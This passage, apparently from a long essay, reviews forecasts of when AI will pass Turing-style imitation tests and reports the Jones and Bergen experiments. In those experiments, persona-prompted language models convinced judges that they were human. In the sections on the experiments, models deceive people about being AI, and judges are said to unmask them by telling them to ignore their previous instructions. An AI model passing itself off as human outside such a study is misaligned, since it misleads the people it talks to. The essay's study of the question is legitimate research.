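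Both men may have been that confident in opposite directions, but it is at least as likely that they had other reasons to bet, such as publicity for their views or for the foundation's new project. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern compares such bets with investing in the stock market and concludes that the scheme works badly both as a prediction market and as a way to raise money for charity. Kurzweil had also been predicting 2029 in print for three years, so he risked little more of his reputation by betting on it.

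The bet also doesn't show whether either man has changed his mind. Traders in a market can buy or sell when they learn something new, which moves the price. Kurzweil and Kapor fixed their positions in April 2002, long before anyone had built a large language model, and the stakes haven't changed since.

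## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus members enter a range of dates for an event and can revise their forecasts later. The site publishes a pooled median, the date by which the group gives the event a 50% chance of happening. On Manifold, people trade shares in outcomes using play money. Smaller panels of forecasters and experts have also pooled their estimates. These forecasts use different definitions of passing an imitation test, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

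### The long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has the strictest conditions on who takes part. The machine must talk with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. The test is also adversarial and informed, and both the judges and the human foils must be experts on current AI and how it fails. The foils' expertise may matter as much as the judges', because a foil who knows what language models do badly can deliberately do those things well.

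The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils. With five foils, half the judges need to rate it above only one of them. The definition is unclear about whether each judge must have two hours with the machine or several judges may share the two hours, which could greatly affect how much evidence each judge collects.

On 22 February 2025, the median forecast among 171 forecasters on Metaculus was 4 December 2028. By 17 October, with 175 forecasters, it had moved to 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the pooled probability ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Forecasts on related questions have moved a good deal since then, so the 2029 date may no longer reflect current opinion.

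### How lenient the pass marks are

When a judge ranks a machine against five human foils and fails it only if it comes last, a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would satisfy the judge five times in six. The table compares this rate with the same machine's rates under other pass marks, assuming that judges rank the candidates independently and at random.

| Test | Foils | Chance of satisfying one judge | Chance of passing |
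|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, long adversarial test | 5 | 83% | 93% with three judges |
| Samotsvety's definition | 5 | 67% | 74% with three judges |
| Loebner silver award | 1 in each pairing | 50% | 69% with four judges |
| 2002 bet, single trial | 3 | judges' ranks combined | 56% with three judges |

Samotsvety, a forecasting group, uses a definition (described below) that requires the machine to beat at least a third of the foils, which means two when there are five.

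A machine could pass Metaculus's test even if experts can often detect it, so a pass would not show that experts can't tell machines from people. If each of three judges ranks the machine last half the time, three times as often as chance, it still has an even chance of passing. An experimenter can also change the difficulty by choosing the number of foils. With one foil, the machine must beat that person to meet the 20 per cent threshold, so a perfect imitator satisfies each judge only half the time. With six foils, it must beat two, and its chance with each judge is 71 per cent, down from 83 per cent with five. The test's difficulty therefore comes from its two-hour length and the expertise of the people involved.

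### Two platforms on the 2002 bet

In October 2025, Barnett's Metaculus question showed an 85 per cent chance of a pass under the bet's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the site's forecast for the long adversarial test. Forecasters gave that test a 50 per cent chance of being passed by May 2029 and a 75 per cent chance by October 2033, so they presumably gave it between 50 and 60 per cent by the end of 2029, when the bet expires. The bet has a much stricter pass mark and requires somebody to convene an official session. Its only easier condition is that the judges and foils need not be AI experts.

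Forecasters may think that expertise outweighs everything else, which would make the two figures consistent. A simpler explanation is that different groups answered the two questions. The question on the bet had 525 forecasters, three times as many as the other one, and the groups could disagree even though they overlap.

Manifold's traders were much less confident. In November 2025, a market linked from Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave a 52 per cent chance of a pass by the end of 2029. That is close to the probability implied by forecasts for the long adversarial test, though play money may also hold the price down. A trader who buys at 85 has to leave the money in the market for four years to gain 15, and may prefer to use it elsewhere.

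### Questions that add other tasks

Metaculus's most popular questions in this area do not ask about an imitation test alone. One comes from a member whom the site lists as Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The full conditions are in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question. A single system must reliably pass the kind of test that would win the Loebner silver award, which means fooling half the judges. It must also:

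- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like the one about the parade permit
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must be unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved a mathematics problem, so that developers can't simply join several specialised programs.

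The companion question, on the "first general AI system", has a harder imitation test and harder additional requirements. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces its conditions. The imitation test lasts two hours, and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The judges, who don't have to be AI experts, ask difficult questions to try to unmask the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and it must do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming.

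These were the medians on four dates, with between about 1,500 and 1,900 forecasters:

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first column does not show an earlier dip in the Metaculus median for weakly general AI. On 31 August 2025 the median was 19 April 2027, and by the following June it had moved about 14 months later. Between June and October 2026 it moved nine months earlier, while the date for general AI moved more than two years earlier. The latest Metaculus forecasts still span a wide range, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

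A system can't meet the conditions for general AI without passing a two-hour adversarial test. Consistent forecasters should therefore give at least an even chance that a machine will be able to pass one by November 2030. By the same reasoning, they should give at least an even chance of a Loebner-silver performance by September 2027.

These changes are much smaller than the earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast for weakly general AI was around 2050 in early 2020, when the question had about 20 forecasters. It later fell to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, by which time the question had 747 forecasters. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system. That alone doesn't discredit the forecast, since a median leaves a 50 per cent chance of a later date.

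### Manifold's market on a high-quality test

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year when a system exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial test. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for machines that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The market's testing criteria, which are still a draft, refer traders to either Barnett's Metaculus question or the 2002 bet, although a perfect imitator would find the bet's pass mark much harder to meet than the question's.

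The page's headline gives an "expected" year, which has ranged from 2031 to 2046. This year is a weighted mean, so a few very late dates can pull it far from the median. When the headline showed 2031, one trader added up the shares for 2025 to 2029 and got 62 per cent, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year.

Even so, a few late dates can't account for a mean of 2046. For the mean to be that close to 2049, the years up to 2029 can have had at most about 15 per cent of the probability in total. Metaculus's median for general AI was no later than 2033 on any of the dates in the table above, so news about AI probably doesn't explain such a late year on Manifold. It is more likely that traders changed their minds about how the market would pay out, or that a few of them moved a thinly traded price. Either way, the headline figure is a poor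 measure of when people expect a machine to be able to pass.

### Two panels from before and after ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The tournament encouraged participants to explain their reasons and persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the results for a question about a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial test reliably, answer questions in many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*.

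The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for the experts as a whole and for the AI specialists among them. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered this question, and nine of the experts were AI specialists. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Metaculus's median for general AI on that day was 2040, two decades earlier than the superforecasters' median, although their question, unlike Metaculus's, did not require a robot.

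One team of participants wrote that if language models kept improving at their recent rate, a system might meet the imitation-test requirement within a decade. Others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had failed to account for the difficulties. Both arguments were reasonable in 2022, but the superforecasters' interval left only a 5 per cent chance of a date before 2035, which now looks much too confident. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance that AI would complete a broadly harder set of tasks by 2030.

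Samotsvety (2023) pooled estimates from eight of the group's forecasters after a meeting on 21 January 2023. The forecasters estimated when a system would be able to pass an adversarial test against a person from the top 5 per cent of the population in general knowledge, who could also consult experts. On average, they gave a 31 per cent chance by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100. Their dates for an even chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. The median was 2038, and two forecasters with later dates raised the average by about three years.

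Such a knowledgeable foil makes one thing easier for the machine, though it may seem to make the test harder. A machine in an ordinary test has to conceal how much it knows, but when the foil can ask experts, an impressive answer about chemistry no longer suggests a machine.

Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Forecasters in general can learn from their mistakes on questions that resolve often, but no long open-ended test has yet produced a result they can learn from.

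### Why the dates moved later

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute test. Yet between February and October of that year, Metaculus's forecast date for the long adversarial test moved five months later, and by the summer of 2026 its date for weakly general AI was later still. These changes could mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about hard tests.

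The passage of time is enough to explain the change. Suppose that in February 2025, forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that a machine would pass the long test by October. When none did, they would have had to spread that 5 per cent over later dates. The new median would then be the date by which they had previously given a 52.5 per cent chance of a pass. In the February forecast, the pooled probability rose from 50 to 75 per cent over about 56 months. If it rose evenly, the extra 2.5 points would take between five and six months, which is almost exactly how far the median moved. The median wait became slightly shorter, from about three years and nine months to three years and seven months.

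The same calculation for weakly general AI gives a longer delay than the one that occurred. In August 2025, forecasters gave about a one-in-three chance of a qualifying system by the following June. When none appeared, their median date should have become about two years later, again assuming an even spread between the quartiles, but it became only 14 months later. Their opinion of the machines may therefore have improved over that period, even though their median date became later. The passage of time can't explain the move to earlier dates by October 2026, so forecasters must have changed their view.

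The other tasks also make the forecast dates for general AI later. In October 2025, the median for the long adversarial test was four years earlier than the median for general AI, even though only the former requires expert judges and foils. The robot and the other requirements presumably account for much of the difference. A system with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four requirements by some date would have only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all. In practice, a more capable system tends to do better at everything, so the chances are related and the true figure would be between 41 and 80 per cent.

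People disagree about which requirement is delaying weakly general AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay written after the release of GPT-4, argues that it is the imitation test, because that is the only requirement where an opponent can look for a weakness and concentrate on it. The essayist found that an unpractised judge could usually identify a bot after two minutes, and could not imagine how forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of a qualifying system by July 2024. None appeared by then. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a commenter adds that a judge can test a model's weakness at board games over text. But a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The trader's explanation has become more plausible since the five-minute results of 2025, because no developer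 gains much from teaching a chatbot to play a 1980s video game.

Small samples make it difficult to read much into any of these movements. The long adversarial test gained only four forecasters in eight months. Existing forecasters may have updated their estimates, but the median could have shifted by several months because a few of them did so or forgot to.

### When a machine can pass but no question resolves

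Manifold's high-quality market and Samotsvety's definition require only that a capable system exist, while other forecasts require evidence of what it can do. Metaculus's long adversarial test requires a credible published report that a machine has passed a well-designed test. Under the original conditions for weakly general AI, a confident, credible statement from the developers is enough. For the bet, only the Long Now Foundation's own test counts.

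These differences could add years. If a machine could already pass the long test, and there were a 30 per cent chance each year of someone running a suitable one, the average wait would be more than three years. The time required should not be the main obstacle. If three judges each spent two hours with the machine and two hours with each of five foils, the judges would need 36 hours in total and the foils 30. A university could organise that if it found eight willing experts.

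Finding a developer who wants to enter may be harder. One trader on Manifold sold their shares because companies train leading models not to appear human, so a test would have to wait for a less restricted model to catch up. Another thought that nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the bet's literal terms. GPT-4.5 partly answers both objections, because it needed only a persona prompt to pose as a person for five minutes. It is unclear whether a prompt would be enough for two hours with an expert.

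A question can also end without any test. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* in September 2021, two years after the final contest. The median forecast from five people was July 2031. About a month after opening the question, Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", presumably because the contest no longer existed.

On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September, which had already passed. Under the original conditions, the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes later. So either forecasters thought there was about a one-in-four chance that such a system had already been announced, or many of them had not updated their estimates.

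### Whether an adversarial test dates the wrong event

Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, objected to the definition of AGI that Samotsvety used. The title refers to the test for identifying androids in the film *Blade Runner*. Sempere argued that people might still find ways to unmask machines long after the machines had changed the economy. A language model might have favourite phrases, miss recent news, fail to read ASCII art or know little about feelings that people seldom discuss, and still do valuable work. A forecast based on an adversarial test could therefore give a date years after the economic change.

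This is a good objection to using the test as a definition of AGI, but not to forecasting when a machine will pass an imitation test, as Turing and Kurzweil did. A commenter on Manifold defends the test's severity, arguing that Turing meant it to demand more than intelligence so that a pass would leave no room for doubt. On that view, the test will be passed late because it was designed to be convincing.

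The tournament's participants did not expect the delay that worried Sempere. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour completely or transform society to a comparable extent. Their median date in the tournament for a system that could pass a two-hour test was 2060, so they evidently expected a machine to pass long before it transformed the economy. The comparison is rough, because 78 superforecasters answered the survey and fewer than half as many had answered the tournament question.

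Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", so they could ignore cases in which a trivial flaw exposed an otherwise capable machine. This makes the forecast harder to score. If a machine failed the test in 2030 because it could not read a picture made of punctuation marks, a forecaster who had given a 40 per cent chance of AGI by that year could still claim that it had arrived.

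## Five-minute experiments with language models

Turing's 1950 forecast describes a much easier test than the two-hour ones on the forecasting platforms. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments under conditions close to those he described, and language models have met his 70 per cent mark in several of them. On most readings, the forecast came true between 2023 and 2026, about 25 years late, although the result depends heavily on the instructions the models received.

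### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, released an imitation test as an online game in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted with one partner for two minutes, usually sending four or five messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

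Jannai and colleagues compare the players' overall accuracy of 68 per cent with Turing's 70 per cent, while acknowledging that he had allowed five minutes. But the overall figure depends on how many partners were bots, and more bots would have lowered it even if they imitated people no better. Players were right about 73 per cent of people and 60 per cent of bots, so an average of 68 implies that bots took part in only about 38 per cent of the games. The 60 per cent is more relevant, but it partly reflects how suspicious the players were, since they also mistook 27 per cent of people for bots.

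The signal detection model used earlier for long conversations can combine the two rates into a rough three-party equivalent. Players called 73 per cent of people and 40 per cent of bots human. If z converts a share into standard deviations (the inverse of Φ), then:

d′ = z(0.73) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.61 + 0.25 ≈ 0.87

three-party accuracy = Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 73%

On this estimate the bots narrowly missed Turing's mark, even though they had to fool players for only two minutes. Many players imitated bots for fun, which made real people harder to recognise. If these players had tried to seem human, the bots would probably have missed the mark by more.

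Some of the players' methods made them worse at identifying bots. In 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players identified bots only 54.7 per cent of the time, probably because they took mistakes as a sign of a human when some bots had instructions to make them. Questions about personal relationships or religious beliefs made almost no difference. Players did better when they brought up geopolitical conflicts, identifying 68 per cent of bots.

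Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, gave judges five minutes with a single candidate and kept the roles of judge and candidate separate. They recruited players through social media and tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. In the 4,730 games they analysed, judges called the best version of GPT-4 human 49.7 per cent of the time and the worst version human 6 per cent of the time. They called ELIZA human in 22 per cent of its games and people human in 66 per cent of theirs. The best prompt told the model to be young, sassy, brief, careless about spelling and bad at maths.

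Judges called several versions of GPT-4 human in more than 30 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen wrote that these versions had met Turing's criterion two decades late, but they doubted that 30 per cent was an appropriate benchmark. They also tried GPT-4 with a prompt from *Human or Not?*, and judges called it human in only 21 per cent of 43 games, about half the rate for all the bots in the original game. The longer conversations may have made it easier to identify, but this was only one of the original game's many prompts, and the judges were different people.

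These players were unpaid, and some of the human candidates pretended to be machines. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), with 500 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each participant played one game, and about 100 judges questioned each kind of candidate. The judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

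Judges identified GPT-4 correctly only 46 per cent of the time, so it easily met Turing's mark. It also met the 50 per cent benchmark that Jones and Bergen prefer. But judges called real people human significantly more often, so they could tell the two groups apart to some extent. Modelled as a three-party test, the result is equivalent to about 59 per cent accuracy, which is low enough to meet Turing's mark but too high for the machine to count as indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen had argued in 2023 that comparing a machine with real people may be unfair, since a person needs only to be honest. But that is also true of Turing's game, and he intended the machine to succeed despite it.

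GPT-3.5's pass rate rose from 14 per cent of 28 games in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2024, with nearly the same prompt. Scores from different experiments are hard to compare because other conditions change too. In 2024 Jones and Bergen used a newer version of the model and a different group of judges, and either could account for the rise.

### Older models against a human foil

Some researchers put models from the same family into three-party tests and found that judges nearly always identified them. *A Rigorous Turing Test* describes ten seven-minute games run by Restrepo Echavarría, in which judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. For the paper's own experiment, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human once.

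The ten games are weak evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ChatGPT-4's win rate runs from almost zero to about 45 per cent, so the model could still meet Turing's mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* reports that Restrepo Echavarría concluded the model's probability of passing was 0.98 per cent. But that figure (10 ÷ 1,024) is the probability that judges who were guessing would give exactly one wrong answer in ten. The 37 games are much stronger evidence, since they put GPT-4-Turbo's win rate at no more than about 14 per cent under those conditions.

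Jones and Bergen argue that a three-party test is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one candidate is human. These reasons don't explain the whole fall from 54 per cent to 3, since the signal detection estimate implies that the GPT-4 of 2024 should have won about 41 per cent of three-party games. The untimed games also differed in the model's version, the setting and the time available. Some combination of these differences and the prompt probably explains most of the gap.

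### The three-party experiment of 2025

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches Turing's forecast. A preprint came out in March 2025, and the full version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in May 2026. Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific. They analysed 1,023 games in all.

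Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being compared with a machine. The judge held two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes for both. A typical conversation contained eight messages, about four from each side. Judges could decide early, and half the games ended within 4.2 minutes. No judge met the same machine twice or learned after a round whether their verdict was right.

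The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa either a plain prompt or a persona prompt, and gave GPT-4o only the plain one. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also explained the rules and the interface and supplied recent news. The persona prompt added a character to imitate, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The selection did not inflate the results because they came from new games.

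The table shows each machine's win rate and whether it meets each of the two pass marks. In the last column, a machine is indistinguishable if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent.

| Machine | Students | Online | Combined | Meets Turing's mark? | Indistinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | yes, in both groups | yes, in both groups |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | yes, in both groups | yes, in both groups |
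| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | online and combined | online only |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | online and combined | online only |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | no | no |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | no | no |

With the persona, both models meet Turing's mark comfortably. Judges facing GPT-4.5 chose correctly in only 27 per cent of games.

Without the persona, the combined results for both models also meet the mark, but not conclusively. GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 44 per cent for its win rate, while LLaMa's interval is about 30 to 47 per cent. Students correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 72 per cent of 65 games and LLaMa in 74 per cent of 53, so both models narrowly failed in that group. With so few games, chance could account for misses of this size.

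ELIZA's score makes it harder to count these plain-prompt results as fulfilling the forecast. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, came within seven points of the forecast's threshold overall and within three among online judges. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group of judges. Its 12-point lead in the combined results is statistically significant, but small for two programs made about sixty years apart.

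Gullibility explains only part of ELIZA's score. Some judges chose it because it was sarcastic or rude and they expected an AI to be polite. In 2023, some judges had thought it too bad to be a current AI. The same program can therefore become more convincing as people's expectations of machines change. At the Loebner contest in 2000, judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, but no entrant could then have benefited from judges' familiarity with ChatGPT. Turing's mark is a fixed percentage, but meeting it was probably easier in 2025 than in 2000, at least for a program that behaves unlike a modern chatbot.

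### What ELIZA was there to check

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA mainly to check whether judges were guessing. If judges pick a machine as the human half the time, the machine may be a perfect imitator, or the judges may be careless and choosing at random. Careless judges would also pick ELIZA half the time. Both groups picked it significantly less often than that, so they were paying enough attention to recognise at least one machine.

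This check rules out pure guessing, but it doesn't show that the experiment could detect a small difference. Among students, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games. The confidence interval for that win rate is about 36 to 55 per cent, so the students' true accuracy could have been as high as 64 per cent. The evidence that LLaMa passed the stricter standard is therefore weak in that group. GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem, because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups, which random guessing can't explain.

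ELIZA also provides a check on the signal detection estimates. The model predicts from the 2024 two-party results that judges in a three-party test would identify ELIZA correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 77 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but one program is not enough to validate the method.

### Why students did better than online judges

Every machine won a larger share of its games with online participants than with students. The gap was about 20 percentage points for LLaMa, with or without the persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human foils and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The models' prompts included the current psychology course list, but students know much more than that about their campus.

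The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while online judges were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get a candidate to say something taboo. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies the researchers compared.

Age may also have mattered, since the students were 21 on average and the online participants 39. Students could compare the model's imitation of a young person with other young people, including themselves. Online judges compared it with foils who were mostly much older, and may have known less about how a teenager would write. Jones and Bergen did not test this explanation, and they found no significant effect of a judge's age within either group.

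An average judge in Turing's sense is presumably more like the online group, which covered a wider range of ages and had less in common with the foils. If so, the online results, which favour the machines, should count for more in scoring the forecast.

### Lay judges, small talk and the persona

Critics have objected that these experiments were too easy. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that they show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well. It adds that unrestricted conversation would reveal weaknesses that the experiments hide.

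The judges were lay people, and Jones and Bergen agree that specialists in AI or psychology might do better. They also suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. But they report that judges who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate. In their earlier results, knowledge of language models improved accuracy in 2023, mostly because people with none did worse than everyone else, but made no difference in 2024. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, so these findings don't show how well a specialist would do. For the 1950 forecast, lay judges are the right choice, since Turing specified an average interrogator.

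Judges also spent much of their time on small talk. They asked about topics like the candidate's day or job in 61 per cent of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning, as the judge does in Turing's examples, in only 12 per cent. Jones and Bergen reply that this reveals what people now consider distinctively human. Computers are so good at arithmetic and chess that a correct answer no longer suggests a person, and verdicts were unusually accurate when judges chose a candidate as the human because it lacked knowledge.

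The reply explains why judges made small talk, but small talk doesn't seem to have helped them find the machine. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Judges who asked about human experiences had done relatively well in the two-party tests, so French's and Kapor's favourite kind of question may have become less effective as models improved. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text is full of descriptions of love and of wind on the face. This evidence doesn't prove that any strategy works, because better judges may have chosen different questions.

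The persona has attracted the most specific criticism. *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares the earlier two-party prompts, with their sassy youngster who was bad at maths, to Eugene Goostman's teenage persona. The 2025 persona was another young person with an informal style. Jones and Bergen give three replies:

- Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. With no prompt at all, a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.
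- Developers could train the same behaviour into a model, so that it needed no persona prompt.
- In a three-party test, a model has to seem more human than the person beside it, and a few superficial tricks would not be enough to do that repeatedly.

The first reply is convincing as far as the forecast is concerned, because Turing predicted what people would be able to program a computer to do, and a prompt is part of the programming. The third is less convincing, because the foils had no persona to help them. A shy or bored participant may seem less human than a carefully designed character, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

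They also concede that the plain-prompt results matter. The prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test, but they still failed to work out how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". This is important if the test is meant to measure the machine's own intelligence, because researchers did part of the work by finding the persona.

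Judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people 73 per cent of the time, so it was not strictly indistinguishable from them. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem, and that some would beat most others in the same game. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembles an unusually convincing person. But its advantage might not last over repeated games, because each judge met it with the persona only once and received no feedback. A judge who had met the same persona several times, and knew it was a machine, could recognise it by its slang.

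### How late the forecast was

The length of the delay after Turing's target date of 2000 depends on which of the forecast's unstated conditions a reader fills in, and how.

| What the forecast requires | First controlled experiment to meet it | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| five minutes with one candidate | GPT-4, 2023 | 23 |
| the same, with preregistration and paid judges | GPT-4, 2024 | 24 |
| five minutes shared between a person and a machine | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, 2025 | 25 |
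| at least five minutes with each | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, 2026 | 26 |
| a machine with no more than 10⁹ digits of storage | none | not yet met |

The third row matches the most natural reading of the forecast, because the 1950 paper describes a three-party game and the forecast mentions five minutes of questioning in total. If Turing meant five minutes for each candidate, the relevant test is a fifteen-minute replication in the PNAS paper, which gave judges about seven and a half minutes for each. The answers under the two readings differ by only a year.

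The table omits *Human or Not?* because its games lasted only two minutes, and Eugene Goostman because its 2014 contest had too few judges.

Turing's fifty-year forecast was too early by twenty-five years, which is a large error. The dates in the table record when somebody ran a suitable experiment, so a model may have been able to pass earlier. The two-party results suggest that GPT-4 with a good persona would have reached Turing's threshold in a five-minute three-party game in 2023 or 2024, but nobody reported a large trial of that game.

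Meeting the mark is also not the same as passing Turing's test. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Who are you?*, as do Copeland and Proudfoot. Jones and Bergen ran no man–woman games, so their results can confirm the prediction but can't show whether a machine meets Copeland's standard.

The successful machines clearly miss only one part of the forecast, the storage figure. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, some 6,500 times the 10⁹ that Turing thought would be enough. If he meant 10⁹ as a limit and not an estimate, only ELIZA would qualify among the machines in the 2025 experiment, and it failed. The success of such large models also doesn't show that a suitable program was possible in 2000, which is what Turing literally predicted.

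## Longer and harder experiments with language models

Judges may run out of time in a five-minute game, so Jones and Bergen repeated their online experiment with fifteen-minute games that judges could not end early. Other researchers have run the test in a different language, chosen judges with special knowledge, or asked whether people miss clues that a better judge would use.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

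Jones and Bergen preregistered the replication and recruited 205 people through Prolific. Each person played two rounds as the judge and two as the human foil, for 396 games in total. A typical conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave its persona prompt to GPT-5. They also tested LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona, and included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

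These are the win rates against online judges in both experiments:

| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

LLaMa is the only language model in both columns. Among online judges, its win rate was nine points lower in the longer experiment than at five minutes. Its pooled five-minute rate matches the 56 per cent from the longer experiment because the pooled figure includes games with students, who were harder to fool and took no part in the longer experiment.

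A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the fall is not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2, so the true effect could still be substantial. ELIZA's win rate fell by a similar amount, which is also not significant by itself. If the two comparisons are independent, two falls like these would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, which is some evidence that the longer games helped judges. However, the two experiments used different people, and online participants may have become better at recognising AI between them.

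ELIZA's result fits the earlier model in which each exchange adds independent evidence. Judges identified it correctly 73 per cent of the time with about four exchanges. The model predicts 84 per cent with eleven, and the actual figure was 83. LLaMa's result doesn't fit the model, because online judges were wrong about it in 65 per cent of the short games but came closer to chance in the long ones. If they had kept collecting the same misleading evidence, they would have been wrong in about 73 per cent of the long games. Perhaps the persona's slang made a strong first impression that wore off.

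Even so, judges had not learned to identify LLaMa. They were right 44 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval reaching only about 52 per cent. This is much stronger evidence that judges cannot tell LLaMa from a person than its five-minute games with students provided. GPT-5 did slightly better than the real people, although the result is borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05).

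Jones and Bergen also looked for an effect of length within each experiment. In the five-minute games, judges were more accurate about LLaMa when the game lasted longer, but less accurate about ELIZA, probably because judges who recognised ELIZA immediately could stop. In the fifteen-minute games, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages made no difference for any of the machines.

More text doesn't necessarily help people spot a machine if they can only read it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and were right 61 per cent of the time. Length had no significant overall effect, though participants did best with eight posts and were close to chance with sixteen, perhaps because they lost focus. They couldn't ask questions that might have drawn a machine into a contradiction.

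### A test in Finnish

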